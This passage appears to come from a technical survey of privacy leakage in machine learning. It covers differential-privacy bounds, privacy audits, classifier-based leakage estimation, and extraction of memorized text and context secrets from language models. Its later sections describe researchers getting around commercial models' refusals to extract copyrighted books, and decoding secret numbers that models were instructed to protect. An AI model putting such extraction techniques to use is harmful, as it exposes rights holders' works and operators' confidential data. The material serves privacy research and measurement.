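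Gaussian noise makes the calculation easy. Suppose the mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1. To find the limit, take the point on the normal curve with the baseline probability below it, move it up by 1, and read off the new probability. For a baseline of 10 percent, the point moves from −1.28 to −0.28, which gives 39 percent. The same mechanism satisfies (4.38, 0.00001)-differential privacy and has a Bayes security of 0.617, so one can compare three limits:

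| Baseline | Limit from (ε, δ) alone | Limit from Bayes security | Limit from the trade-off function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 44.5% | 38.9% |
| 1% | 79.8% | 38.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.80% | 38.3% | 0.33% |

The trade-off function gives by far the best limit for secrets that are hard to guess in advance. At a baseline of 50 percent, Bayes security gives a better one. The proof by Kulynych and colleagues treats each possible record separately, so it does not use the fact that an observer who guesses one value cannot also be right about another. Their tighter version for attributes with two values also gives 69.1 percent in the first row.

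The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is far more useful than capacity for a single record. For one step of the 13,700-weight network in the previous section, with noise at σ = 1.23 and each record's whole gradient clipped to length 1, the capacity for one record was about 10⁴¹. For the same step, if the observer has a shortlist of 1,000 equally likely photographs, the trade-off function limits the chance of picking the right one to 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a blind guess.

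If the baseline is unknown, one can use the largest gap between 1 − f(baseline) and the baseline over all possible baselines, which is the total variation distance. For μ = 1, this gap is 38 percentage points, at a baseline of 31 percent.

### The census and the cost of noise

Kulynych and colleagues applied their bound to the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard conversion, an observer's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points above the baseline. A bound based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant that averages the privacy loss, limits the rise to 73 points, and their bound, which uses the trade-off function, limits it to 52. Across the eight geographic levels of the release, their bound was up to 33 percent lower than the Rényi bound.

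They also consider a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and give an increase of less than 0.001 points. That figure makes sense if success means a correct yes-or-no answer, because always guessing "healthy" is already right 99.99 percent of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The increase must be larger if the observer's target itself has a baseline of 1 in 10,000, such as a particular combination of rare attributes. A curve that allows an increase of 52 points at its widest allows at least 0.01 points at this baseline. If the curve is Gaussian, the chance of success could rise from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent.

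A tighter bound lets a trainer reach the same level of risk with less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and capped attack success at 15 percentage points above the baseline. Their bound required about 20 percent less noise than the Rényi method, and accuracy rose from 52 percent, barely better than chance on this two-way task, to 70 percent. The improvement came entirely from the tighter bound, since the training algorithm and the limit on risk stayed the same.

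The choice of baseline is also a weakness, because a publisher can make a release look safe by assuming an observer who knows very little. With μ = 1, a baseline of 0.01 percent gives an increase of only 0.32 points, but the same release could raise a better-informed observer's success rate by 38 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically low baseline would amount to "privacy theater" and ask publishers to justify their choice. For example, they suggest using the general HIV rate for a marketer who targets nobody in particular, and a rate based on the person's demographics for a journalist who has looked someone up. As with any differential privacy guarantee, the protection covers one record, which for a language model trained on web pages may be a single document.

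### How close a reconstruction can get

A success rate suits secrets for which a guess is either right or wrong, such as a diagnosis. For a photograph, the average error is a more natural measure, because even a blurry reconstruction may do harm. The October 2026 bound by Bourne and Allison, introduced in the previous section, assumes the same observer, who here also knows the distribution the records come from.

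The bound combines γ, the number of bits that training reveals about one record, with h, the entropy of the data, which measures how uncertain the observer was to begin with. For the run with p = 0.001, T = 5,000 and σ = 1, γ is about 0.006 bits. For a record described by m numbers, apart from a small correction,

average squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

For one normally distributed number, 0.006 bits can reduce the typical error by at most 0.4 percent.

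The entropy of real photographs is hard to measure, so Bourne and Allison estimate a lower limit from a sample of images, with 95 percent confidence. They split each image into small blocks because the estimate breaks down for thousands of pixels at once. The calculation assumes that the observer can use all γ bits on every block at the same time, which no real observer can do. In their tests, this assumption caused most of the measurable looseness in the guarantee. Counting only the bits each block could actually receive raised the guaranteed error by 0.10 to 0.33 times the error of a blind guess.

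An analyst can choose which features of an image count toward the error. Bourne and Allison repeated the calculation with LPIPS, which uses the internal features of an image-recognition network to measure how different two images look to a person. By this measure, the guaranteed error on CelebA with ε = 16 was 59 percent of a blind guess's error, compared with 51 percent for pixels in the previous section. An analyst could also apply the method to one region of a medical scan.

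Because the result is an average, it can hide rare but severe leaks, as Bayes security can. For example, a mechanism that published a record in full 1 percent of the time and revealed nothing otherwise would still leave 99.5 percent of the typical error. The trade-off function would show the problem, because it would allow a success rate of 1 percent even at a baseline near zero.

### When only the final weights are public

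All of these limits assume that the observer sees every update. Cherubin and colleagues could not derive a lower limit for an observer who has only the final weights. The unknown record changes the weights at the first step that includes it, and from then on it changes the gradients of all the other records. An observer who sees every step can account for this because they know the weights at which each gradient was computed, but for one who sees only the final weights, the altered gradients are a further source of leakage. Cherubin and colleagues tried to track the probability that the record had already affected the run, but it soon approaches 1, which makes the resulting limits trivial.

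Hiding the intermediate models does help under strong assumptions, which neural networks do not meet. If the loss is smooth and convex, meaning that it has a single valley, the leak from the final weights levels off as training continues, while the standard limit on the leak keeps growing.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, instead propose a rule of thumb that calculates the leak as if the loss were linear in the weights, so that a record's gradient never changes. The final weights are then the starting weights plus a sum of gradients and noise, and the observer sees only the total. In the run with p = 0.001, T = 5,000 and σ = 1, the record adds about 5 units to that total if it was in the training set, while the noise has a standard deviation of 71. The advantage from the final weights is 0.028. An observer who saw every step would have a larger advantage,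 0.037, because they could notice the steps at which the record stood out.

These numbers compare a training set with and without the record. For two candidate records with opposite gradients, the linear calculation gives an advantage of 0.056, the same as the formula of Cherubin and colleagues. The two agree because the formula replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution, which discards the same information that someone who sees only the total lacks. The formula therefore slightly underestimates the advantage of the observer they had in mind, but it is about right for someone who sees only the final weights, if the loss behaves as though it were linear.

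Steinke and colleagues tested their rule by training 512 image classifiers with a canary and 512 without, using settings with a standard ε of 8. They then calculated the smallest ε consistent with how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. When the other training data were ordinary photographs, the measured values stayed well below the rule's prediction. When they set all the other gradients to zero and simulated 100,000 runs of each kind, the measured values came close to the prediction except for very short runs. When they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model on dialogues, the standard ε was 8, the rule gave 6.0 and the measured value was only about 2.1.

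Steinke and colleagues constructed cases that break the rule, so it is not a guarantee. In one, a term that pulls the weights back towards zero during training removes more of the noise than of the canary's signal. In another, they designed the data so that the final weights encode the whole history of the run. *It's Our Loss* (2024) shows that the final weights can leak as much as all the intermediate ones together, using a specially built non-convex loss. Any better guarantee for the final model therefore has to assume something about the loss, and nobody has yet found an assumption that is both provable for real networks and strong enough to help.

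Researchers disagree about how much the standard limit overstates the risk for ordinary models. Steinke and colleagues describe a large gap between the theory and the best attacks on final weights. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues were more pessimistic, citing attacks on final models that demonstrate an ε close to the theoretical one. The results depend heavily on what the tester may control, such as the canary's gradient or the rest of the data.

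Modi and colleagues also show that a trainer can reopen the gap between the theoretical and measured ε. They add a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record with the privately trained model and drops outliers. Two training sets that differ in one record still differ in at most one record after filtering, so the theoretical ε stays the same. With the filter in place, a wide range of planted images gave a measured ε near zero, and accuracy hardly fell. Canaries they designed to pass the filter also did worse than they would have without it. Modi and colleagues offer two explanations: either the filtered training leaks less than the theory allows, or the tests miss some of the leakage. The second is hard to rule out, since most of these tests plant unusual records and the filter removes them.

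## Estimating leakage from samples when the channel is unknown

The bounds in the last few sections rest on formulas for the noise that a trainer adds. An ordinary neural network has no such formula, and even for DP-SGD nobody can write down the whole channel from one person's record to the finished model. Researchers can still estimate the leakage by repeatedly drawing a secret from the prior, running the system with it and recording the observation. For membership, this means training many models, some with the record and some without.

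### Counting frequencies

The simplest method fills in the channel table with relative frequencies. If 1,000 models trained with the record give 790 high scores, the entry for "member, high" is 0.79. The usual formulas then give the leakage. Two well-known tools, leakiEst and LeakWatch, work this way. According to *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), LeakWatch needs far more runs than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of possible observations, which is a million for 100 secrets and 10,000 observations.

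Leakage estimates are unreliable when many observations appear only once or never in the sample. Suppose the service returns its confidence to six decimal places, so nearly every score in the list is unique. An analyst who calculates the leak from that list finds each score paired with only one secret and concludes that the score reveals membership perfectly. An analyst who tests the table on new runs finds that the new scores are missing from it, falls back on the best blind guess, and concludes that nothing leaks. Neither conclusion is a useful estimate of the leak. Response times have the same problem because they vary continuously, which gives the table infinitely many columns.

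If all N observations are equally likely, the share still unseen after n runs is about (1 − 1/N)^n. With 10,000 observations, 37 percent are still unseen after 10,000 runs and 5 percent after 30,000.

### Measuring a leak with a classifier

Cherubin and colleagues do not use the table. The posterior Bayes vulnerability, the chance that the best single guess is right, equals one minus the Bayes risk, which is the error of the best possible classifier that predicts the secret from the observation.

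A classifier f names one secret, f(y), for each observation y. It is right with probability

the sum, over all observations y, of π[f(y)] · C[f(y), y]

The best classifier picks the largest entry in each column of the joint table, so no other classifier can be more accurate. The accuracy of any classifier is therefore a lower bound on the vulnerability, apart from sampling error. In the membership example with the 50/50 prior, always answering "member" is right 50 percent of the time, and the best rule is right 75 percent of the time. On 1,000 new runs, the sampling error is typically about 1.4 percentage points. The runs must be new because a classifier that memorizes its examples can score 100 percent on those examples, however little the system leaks.

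A learning method is universally consistent if its error approaches the Bayes risk on every system as the number of examples grows. Nearest neighbor predicts the secret recorded with the observation closest to the new one, and it is universally consistent when the number of possible observations is finite. For continuous observations, it has to take a vote among k neighbors, where k grows with the number of examples but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of them. One version in the paper sets k to the natural logarithm of the number of examples, so it uses nine neighbors for 10,000 examples.

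Neighbors help because a new score of 0.731204 probably means much the same as a previously observed score of 0.731198. Nearby values also tend to have similar meanings for response times, signal strengths and most privacy noise.

### Why no method has a guaranteed speed

Universal consistency does not determine how many examples are enough. David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, published in 1996, shows that, averaged over all possible systems, every learning method does no better than random guessing on observations missing from the examples. For any system where a method guesses an unseen observation correctly, another system matches it on everything seen so far but makes that guess wrong, so a method that learns quickly on some systems must learn slowly on others.

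Cherubin and colleagues built a system to defeat nearest neighbor. It has 10,000 outputs arranged in a ring. One secret produces only the even-numbered outputs and the other only the odd-numbered ones, so every output gives the secret away, but its immediate neighbors point to the wrong answer. After 10,000 examples, counting is still wrong on 18 percent of new runs and nearest neighbor on 32 percent. (The formula printed in the paper gives 47 percent for nearest neighbor because it counts some cases twice. The paper's measurements fit the lower figure.)

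An analyst who has continuous observations and makes no assumptions about the system cannot even put a confidence interval around the Bayes risk. If a classifier's error levels off, it may have reached the true minimum, or it may fall further with ten times the data.

### Sample sizes and errors

The paper tested the methods on artificial systems whose Bayes risk is known. The table gives the number of examples each method needed.

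| System | Bayes risk | Required accuracy | Counting | Nearest neighbor | Vote of ln n neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, light noise | 0.7% | Within 1 percentage point | 127,206 | 439 | 899 |
| Same size, heavy noise | 60% | Within 5% of the true risk | 205,824 | 205,266 | 199,604 |
| 100 secrets, 100,000 outputs | 36% | Within 10% of the true risk | Over 500,000 | Over 500,000 | 2,967 |
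| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random table | 98% | Within 0.5% of the true risk | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| The ring | 0 | Within 5 percentage points | 22,908 | 29,863 | 112,467 |

The nearest-neighbor method has a large advantage when the system leaks almost everything, but none when heavy noise makes the secrets hard to tell apart. This limits its value for testing private training, which deliberately adds heavy noise. The paper's tool runs all the methods and keeps whichever converges fastest.

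A more realistic test used check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing app, in a square of San Francisco divided into 400 cells. A privacy mechanism moves each reported position by a random amount, and the observer guesses the true cell. A blind guess is right about 9 percent of the time. The paper gives its results in bits of min-entropy leakage, which convert to these success rates:

| How much the likelihood falls per 100 meters | True vulnerability | F-BLEAU's estimate | leakiEst's estimate |
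|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Three quarters | 54% | 53% | 63% |
| Seven eighths | 69% | 69% | 75% |

The classifier slightly underestimates the leakage, as expected of a lower bound. Counting greatly overestimates it where the noise is greatest, because the 100,000 examples were spread over a grid of 115,600 possible outputs.

Small samples can also make classifier results hard to interpret. Some European passports used to respond to a replayed message after a slightly different delay if it came from an earlier session with the same passport, which let a stranger track the holder. Researchers proposed padding the delays, and leakiEst then found no evidence of a leak in two of the four sets of passport timings. In those two cases, F-BLEAU recognized the passport 51 and 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the F-BLEAU paper presents this as proof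 that an attack exists. With only about 1,000 timings, chance alone could easily produce the 51 percent, but it is a less likely explanation for the 54.

### Observers with other goals

Bayes vulnerability covers only an observer who has one try to guess the exact secret. Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, extended the classifier method to any gain function. They relabel the data so that an ordinary classifier learns the best action instead of the most likely secret. This avoids training a neural network to maximize the gain directly, which is difficult because gradient descent needs a smooth function and gains usually jump between values.

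The insurer from the earlier sections shows how this works. The method needs non-negative gains, so add 1 to each of the insurer's, which makes them 6 for flagging a member, 0 for flagging a non-member and 1 for leaving someone alone. Now take 1,000 recorded pairs with a 10 percent prior. The analyst replaces each pair with copies labeled by action, and makes as many copies for each action as that action would have earned:

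| Recorded pair | Number | Copies labeled "flag" | Copies labeled "leave alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member, high | 80 | 480 | 80 |
| Member, low | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Non-member, high | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Non-member, low | 630 | 0 | 630 |

Among the copies with a high score, 480 are labeled "flag" and 350 "leave alone". Among those with a low score, 650 are labeled "leave alone" and 120 "flag". A classifier trained on the copies therefore learns the insurer's best strategy, while one trained on the original labels would always predict "non-member". The best strategy matches the labels of 480 + 650 = 1,130 copies. Dividing by the 1,000 original pairs gives 1.13, and subtracting the added 1 gives 0.13, the same g-vulnerability as the direct calculation. The method works in general because the number of copies of an action paired with an observation is proportional to the expected gain from that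 action.

In practice, the analyst tries the learned strategy on new, unaltered pairs and averages the gains. Large or fractional gains can make the relabeled data unmanageably big. An analyst who can choose the system's inputs can instead draw an action with probability proportional to its average gain under the prior, then draw a secret that would reward that action. The analyst runs the system on the secret and labels the output with the action. This keeps the data small but adds randomness, and it was usually a little less accurate.

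Romanelli and colleagues compared a neural network, nearest neighbors and counting on four problems:

- **Two guesses at a number.** There were ten secrets and 16,000 outputs with random noise, and the true vulnerability was 0.892. With 10,000 to 50,000 training samples, both learning methods were far more accurate than counting. Relabeling multiplied the data by nine.
- **Guessing a location approximately.** The observer earned 4 for the right cell of a map and less for cells nearby. With only 400 possible outputs, counting could keep up.
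- **Finding a seriously ill patient.** A hospital published noisy counts of heart patients by severity, and the observer earned double for correctly detecting whether a severe case was included.
- **Learning one bit of a password.** A program compared a 128-bit password bit by bit and stopped at the first mismatch, so its running time gave away how far it got, even with random delays. An observer who knew six bits wanted the seventh. The gain function reduced 2¹²⁸ secrets to two answers, and every method did well.

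The neural network beat nearest neighbors in all four cases. A network that is too simple finds too little leakage, so the paper suggests trying several designs and reporting the one with the highest estimate. The analyst should then estimate leakage again with that design on data not used to choose it, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates the result.

The paper's formulas also separate the error in measuring a strategy's average gain from the error in finding the best strategy. If gains lie between 0 and 1, about 19,000 new samples are enough to measure a given strategy's average gain to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the system. Guaranteeing that the strategy is close to the best one is much harder. In the two-guess problem, which has 45 possible answers for each of 16,000 outputs, the formula requires about 1.2 billion training samples. That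 is a worst case, and 50,000 samples worked well, but confirming this required knowing the true value.

All these methods can miss rare outputs. If a language model prints a patient's record in one reply out of a million, as in the earlier example, an analyst who collects 100,000 replies has a 90 percent chance of never seeing that record.

### At least this much, at most this much

A working attack gives a lower bound on how much a system leaks, and a mathematical proof about the system gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, as they are at 75 percent in the membership example with the 50/50 prior, they determine the leakage exactly. Usually they differ, and the true leakage is somewhere between them.

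People often treat a lower bound on leakage as an upper bound. HAMP, a defense against membership inference, hides a model's confidence but leaves its top label unchanged, so an attack that uses the confidence reveals little. But Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only the labels. It queries the model on an image under 18 small shifts and flips and measures how often the model returns the label it was trained on. The attack identified 28.5 percent of the mislabeled canaries in HAMP's training data while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the others.

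### Privacy auditing

A privacy audit compares the two kinds of number for a training procedure with a proven ε. The auditor plants a canary, trains some models with it and some without, and counts how often an attack tells them apart. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

or about ln(TPR/FPR), as *UniAud* (2025) writes it. An attack that catches half the members and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-members shows that ε is at least ln 10, or 2.3. If the lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* counts this as evidence that the claim is false. Audits can also estimate the leakage to realistic observers, who see less than the proof assumes, as Annamalai and colleagues explain.

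An audit has to allow for chance when it counts the attack's errors, and this severely limits how much leakage it can confirm. Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the attack classifies all 400 correctly. The true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5 percent, so the audit supports an ε of only about 4.2, even if the model leaks everything. Confirming an ε of 8 would take roughly 9,000 models of each kind.

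Auditors can get around this by assuming that the trade-off curve has a Gaussian shape and extrapolating from the error rates they can measure. They can also plant thousands of canaries in a single training run and treat each as a separate test, a method that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced in 2023.

Earlier one-run audits turned each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the scores. At every training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction, then adds up the results for that canary. Over 2,500 steps, the totals for absent and included canaries follow two bell curves whose centers are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the auditor calculates a lower bound on ε from the fitted curves. With 5,000 canaries in an image classifier trained at a proven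 ε of 8, the lower bound was 6.65. On the same task, a 2023 method gave 3.33 and a later one by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri gave 4.70.

They then introduced bugs into the training code while still claiming an ε of 8:

| Bug | True ε | 2023 method | Mahloujifar's method | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
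| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Only the Gaussian method gives a bound above 8 for all three bugs, and the 2023 method would have missed them all. The Gaussian method's extra power depends on the scores being Gaussian. The older methods don't assume this, so their bounds are weaker but safer.

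### How large the gap is

The figure of 6.65 applies to an observer who sees every update and to canaries that are artificial gradients concentrated on a single weight, which no real photograph would produce. Tests closer to ordinary use give much lower estimates. At a proven ε of 10, Modi and colleagues examined only the final model and planted altered or mislabeled images. They estimated ε at between 2.45 and 3.46 for handwritten digits, and between 0.47 and 2.93 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. These estimates may be too high, because they rely on the Gaussian extrapolation and on choosing the best attack threshold on the same data, and the paper gives counterexamples to both shortcuts. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports even lower figures from one-run audits that used random images as canaries, where the estimated ε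 was 0.15 for a network trained from scratch at a proven ε of 8, and 0.48 for one that started from a publicly trained model.

If the true ε were 0.48, an observer who starts with a 10 percent prior could become at most 15 percent sure that someone was a member, far below the 99.7 percent that ε = 8 allows. But an estimate of 0.48 does not rule out a true value of 8. Audits of the same kind of network at the same proven ε have produced estimates from 0.15 to 6.65, depending on what the auditor may see, what they plant and how they analyze the scores. This spread is good evidence that planted photographs are much harder to detect than the proof guarantees, but it gives little information about the best attack that nobody has tried.

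Results for language models are similar, but fewer of the numbers are firm. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the public archive of Enron emails, with proven values of 4 and 8. The audits mostly gave estimates above 1 when training adjusted all the weights. With LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the model, the audits often could not detect values above 1.

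The choice of canary may explain some of these low results. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had Google's Gemma 3 write strange but grammatical emails by making its word choices more random than usual. They planted 3,000 of these emails in the training data as canaries, held back another 3,000 for comparison, and measured how much more likely fine-tuning made each one. In some tests with differentially private training, these canaries leaked detectably when every other kind showed almost no leakage. They conclude that a low audit result is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

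They also tested what happens when a company keeps the fine-tuned model private and releases only text it generated. They trained a second model on 100,000 generated emails and checked whether it had become more familiar with the planted ones. It had, though the signal was much weaker than in the original model's weights.

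## What a language model's replies leak

A language model's replies can reveal passages from its training data or private text from its context window. Text in the context window never enters the weights, so training with differential privacy doesn't protect it.

### Counting the possible replies

The data-processing inequality implies that replies reveal no more about the training data, on average, than the weights do, no matter how many questions a customer asks. So if the trainer used DP-SGD, the earlier limits on what the weights reveal about one record also apply to all the replies together.

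Without noise in training there is no such limit, but a reply's Bayes capacity is still at most the number of possible replies. A classifier that returns one of ten labels can multiply an observer's expected gain by at most 10 per question. A service that returns the last digit of a random four-digit PIN reaches this limit, raising the chance of guessing the PIN from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. After k questions the limit is 10^k, even if the observer chooses each question based on the previous answers.

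This bound is useless for free text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Meta's Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A one-token reply therefore has more possible values than a four-digit PIN, and a 50-token reply has about 10²²⁵. Drawing each token only from the 40 most likely candidates, a common setting in research, does not fix this, because the secret can affect which 40 those are. An operator can make the bound useful by restricting the replies, for example to "approved" or "declined".

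### Extraction as vulnerability

Since the bound is too loose to be useful for ordinary replies, researchers measure what an observer can recover. They usually give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the rest. The rest of the passage is the secret, and the reply is the observer's guess. The success rate is a lower bound on the posterior vulnerability for an observer who already has the first part.

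Most early tests made the model choose the likeliest token at every step, so each passage simply passed or failed. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this verdict with a probability. The chance p that the model writes the exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate p in one pass through the text, without sampling thousands of replies. The chance that the continuation appears at least once in n independent replies is

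1 − (1 − p)^n

In one example, the open model Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation and then went wrong because the correct next token ranked second, so the old test would record no leak. With ordinary random sampling, the model writes the whole continuation 16.2 percent of the time, which gives it an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten replies. Counting success within n tries suits an observer who can easily check guesses, such as a thief testing credit card numbers.

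A model can also continue a passage correctly because the text is predictable, so the test needs a baseline. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 similar ones from entries dated after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and counted exact continuations:

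| Length of continuation | Training passages | Baseline from later passages | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.7 points | 4.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.7 points | 18.5 |

Predictability alone would produce about a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions. The ratio and the difference rank the two lengths in opposite orders, which can happen when the baselines differ. A 50-token match is rarer than a 10-token match but much better evidence that the model memorized the passage. The ratio for 50 tokens is probably too low, because its baseline comes from a single later passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

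Earlier researchers had trouble with the case where a user pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model repeats training data almost perfectly, but it repeats new text just as well, so the same comparison gives zero leakage about the training data.

### Averages over passages and books

An average extraction rate can hide a leak, just as an average over outputs can. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. In a random sample from Books3, a collection of pirated books in the training data, they could extract only about 0.6 percent of 50-token passages from Llama 3.1 70B. But passages that the model completes at least half the time cover 43 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure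 is 0.12 percent. A 50 percent chance of getting 50 tokens right requires an average probability of 98.6 percent per token, and a model almost never reaches that on text it has not memorized.

Memorization can also be too weak to show up in replies. In their July 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the later book had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, so a higher probability suggests memorization. Passages above that level cover 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book lies in passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 tries. Someone sending a thousand requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be very likely to see a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹.

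A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is at least a million times more likely than anything in the later book, but still too unlikely for any customer to see. Its multiplicative leak is therefore very large, while its additive leak is negligible. Someone with the weights and a copy of the book can calculate the passage's probability and conclude that the model was trained on it. Giving customers only the replies, and not the weights, removes nearly all of the leak for these passages.

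Exact matching underestimates leakage, because it misses copies that differ by as little as a comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also count continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. This amounts to a gain function that rewards near misses. On Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data, counting near matches raised the share with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of extraction from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. Llama 2 70B had no chance of reproducing some passages from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but a chance above 85 percent of producing a close match. Often the only difference was a space next to a dash. The near-match figures are lower bounds, because the search adds up the probabilities of only the close matches it finds.

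Commercial services add filters and train their models to refuse some requests. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial models to continue books from their opening lines. Counting only long, nearly exact stretches, plain requests recovered 76.8 percent of a Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. After the researchers got around the refusals, Claude produced 95.8 percent of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10 percent or less. Harry Potter is an extreme case because the internet is full of copies and quotations, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a model would reveal of a private document that appeared once in its training data.

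### A protected number in the context

When the secret is in the context, an observer can learn the channel without access to the victim's system. Everyone uses the same public model, so the observer can give it made-up secrets and record the replies. The theory's usual assumption that the observer knows the channel is therefore nearly true here.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested eight commercial models in this way. They gave each model a random number with an instruction never to reveal it, and then made harmless requests, such as for a recipe or a list of random numbers. All eight refused every direct request for the number. For each model and each length of number, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per secret for each of 18 kinds of request. They trained a decoder, a small language model that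 guesses the secret from the replies, on most of the secrets and tested it on a tenth of them. The best results were:

- **One digit:** the decoder was always right for six of the eight models, 99 percent of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Chance is 10 percent.
- **Two digits:** it always got both digits right for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance is 1 percent.
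- **Four digits:** it got all four right 82 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance is 0.01 percent.
- **Eight digits:** it got 41 percent of individual digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance is 10 percent.

Reaching 82 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 required follow-up requests that depended on the digits already guessed. Without them, the figure was 44 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same follow-ups lowered the figure from 44 percent to 23 percent.

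Fairoze and colleagues report that neither GPT-5.4 nano nor Grok 4.1 Fast leaked above chance for secrets of four digits or more. That claim is slightly too strong, since they also report that the decoder guessed the first digit of Grok 4.1 Fast's eight-digit secrets more than 30 percent of the time.

The perfect score at two digits comes from about 100 test secrets, so the true rate could be around 97 percent. Every value in the test had appeared in the decoder's training data. This is realistic, because an observer can try all 100 two-digit numbers in advance. A harder test used values that the decoder had never seen and put three other numbers in the context. Recovery fell to 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with wide variation because each run tested only ten values. The decoder recovered the other numbers, which the model did not have to protect, only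 at the chance rate of about 1 percent.

### Leaking by avoidance

Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes from avoidance. A model instructed to keep the number 42 secret tends to omit it when listing random numbers, and an observer can notice the omission.

If a model never picks its secret but otherwise picks uniformly from the 100 numbers from 00 to 99, an observer who sees 20 numbers has only a 1.2 percent chance of guessing the secret, up from 1 percent. The chance is 7.5 percent after 200 numbers and 99.8 percent after 1,000. Ten lists of 25 numbers would give about 12 percent, far below what the decoder achieved with the leakiest models, so their replies probably depend on the secret in other ways too. Their picks are also far from uniform. If a model nearly always includes 47 in its "random" lists, a single list without it is a strong clue that 47 is the secret.

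The researchers measured avoidance by how much less often a model printed its secret than expected by chance. Across the eight models, avoidance and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical ranking. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between the leaky and resistant models. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

The wording of the instruction affected how much the replies leaked. With a long, formal confidentiality policy, the decoder got 64 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right. With one short sentence asking the model to keep the number private, it got 5 percent, below the 10 percent expected by chance. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. An operator who uses a stern instruction to protect a secret may therefore make it easier to guess. The low figures are less certain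 than the high ones, because the researchers trained the decoder on a different instruction and did not retrain it. A decoder trained on the short instruction might have found more.

### What the "channel entropy" measures

The paper also gives results in bits, under the name "channel entropy". For each digit, the researchers take the probability that the decoder assigned to the true value, convert it to bits with log₂(1/probability), and average over the test secrets. They then add the averages for all the digits. For a two-digit secret, a decoder that assigns equal probability to every digit scores 6.64 bits, and a perfect one scores 0.

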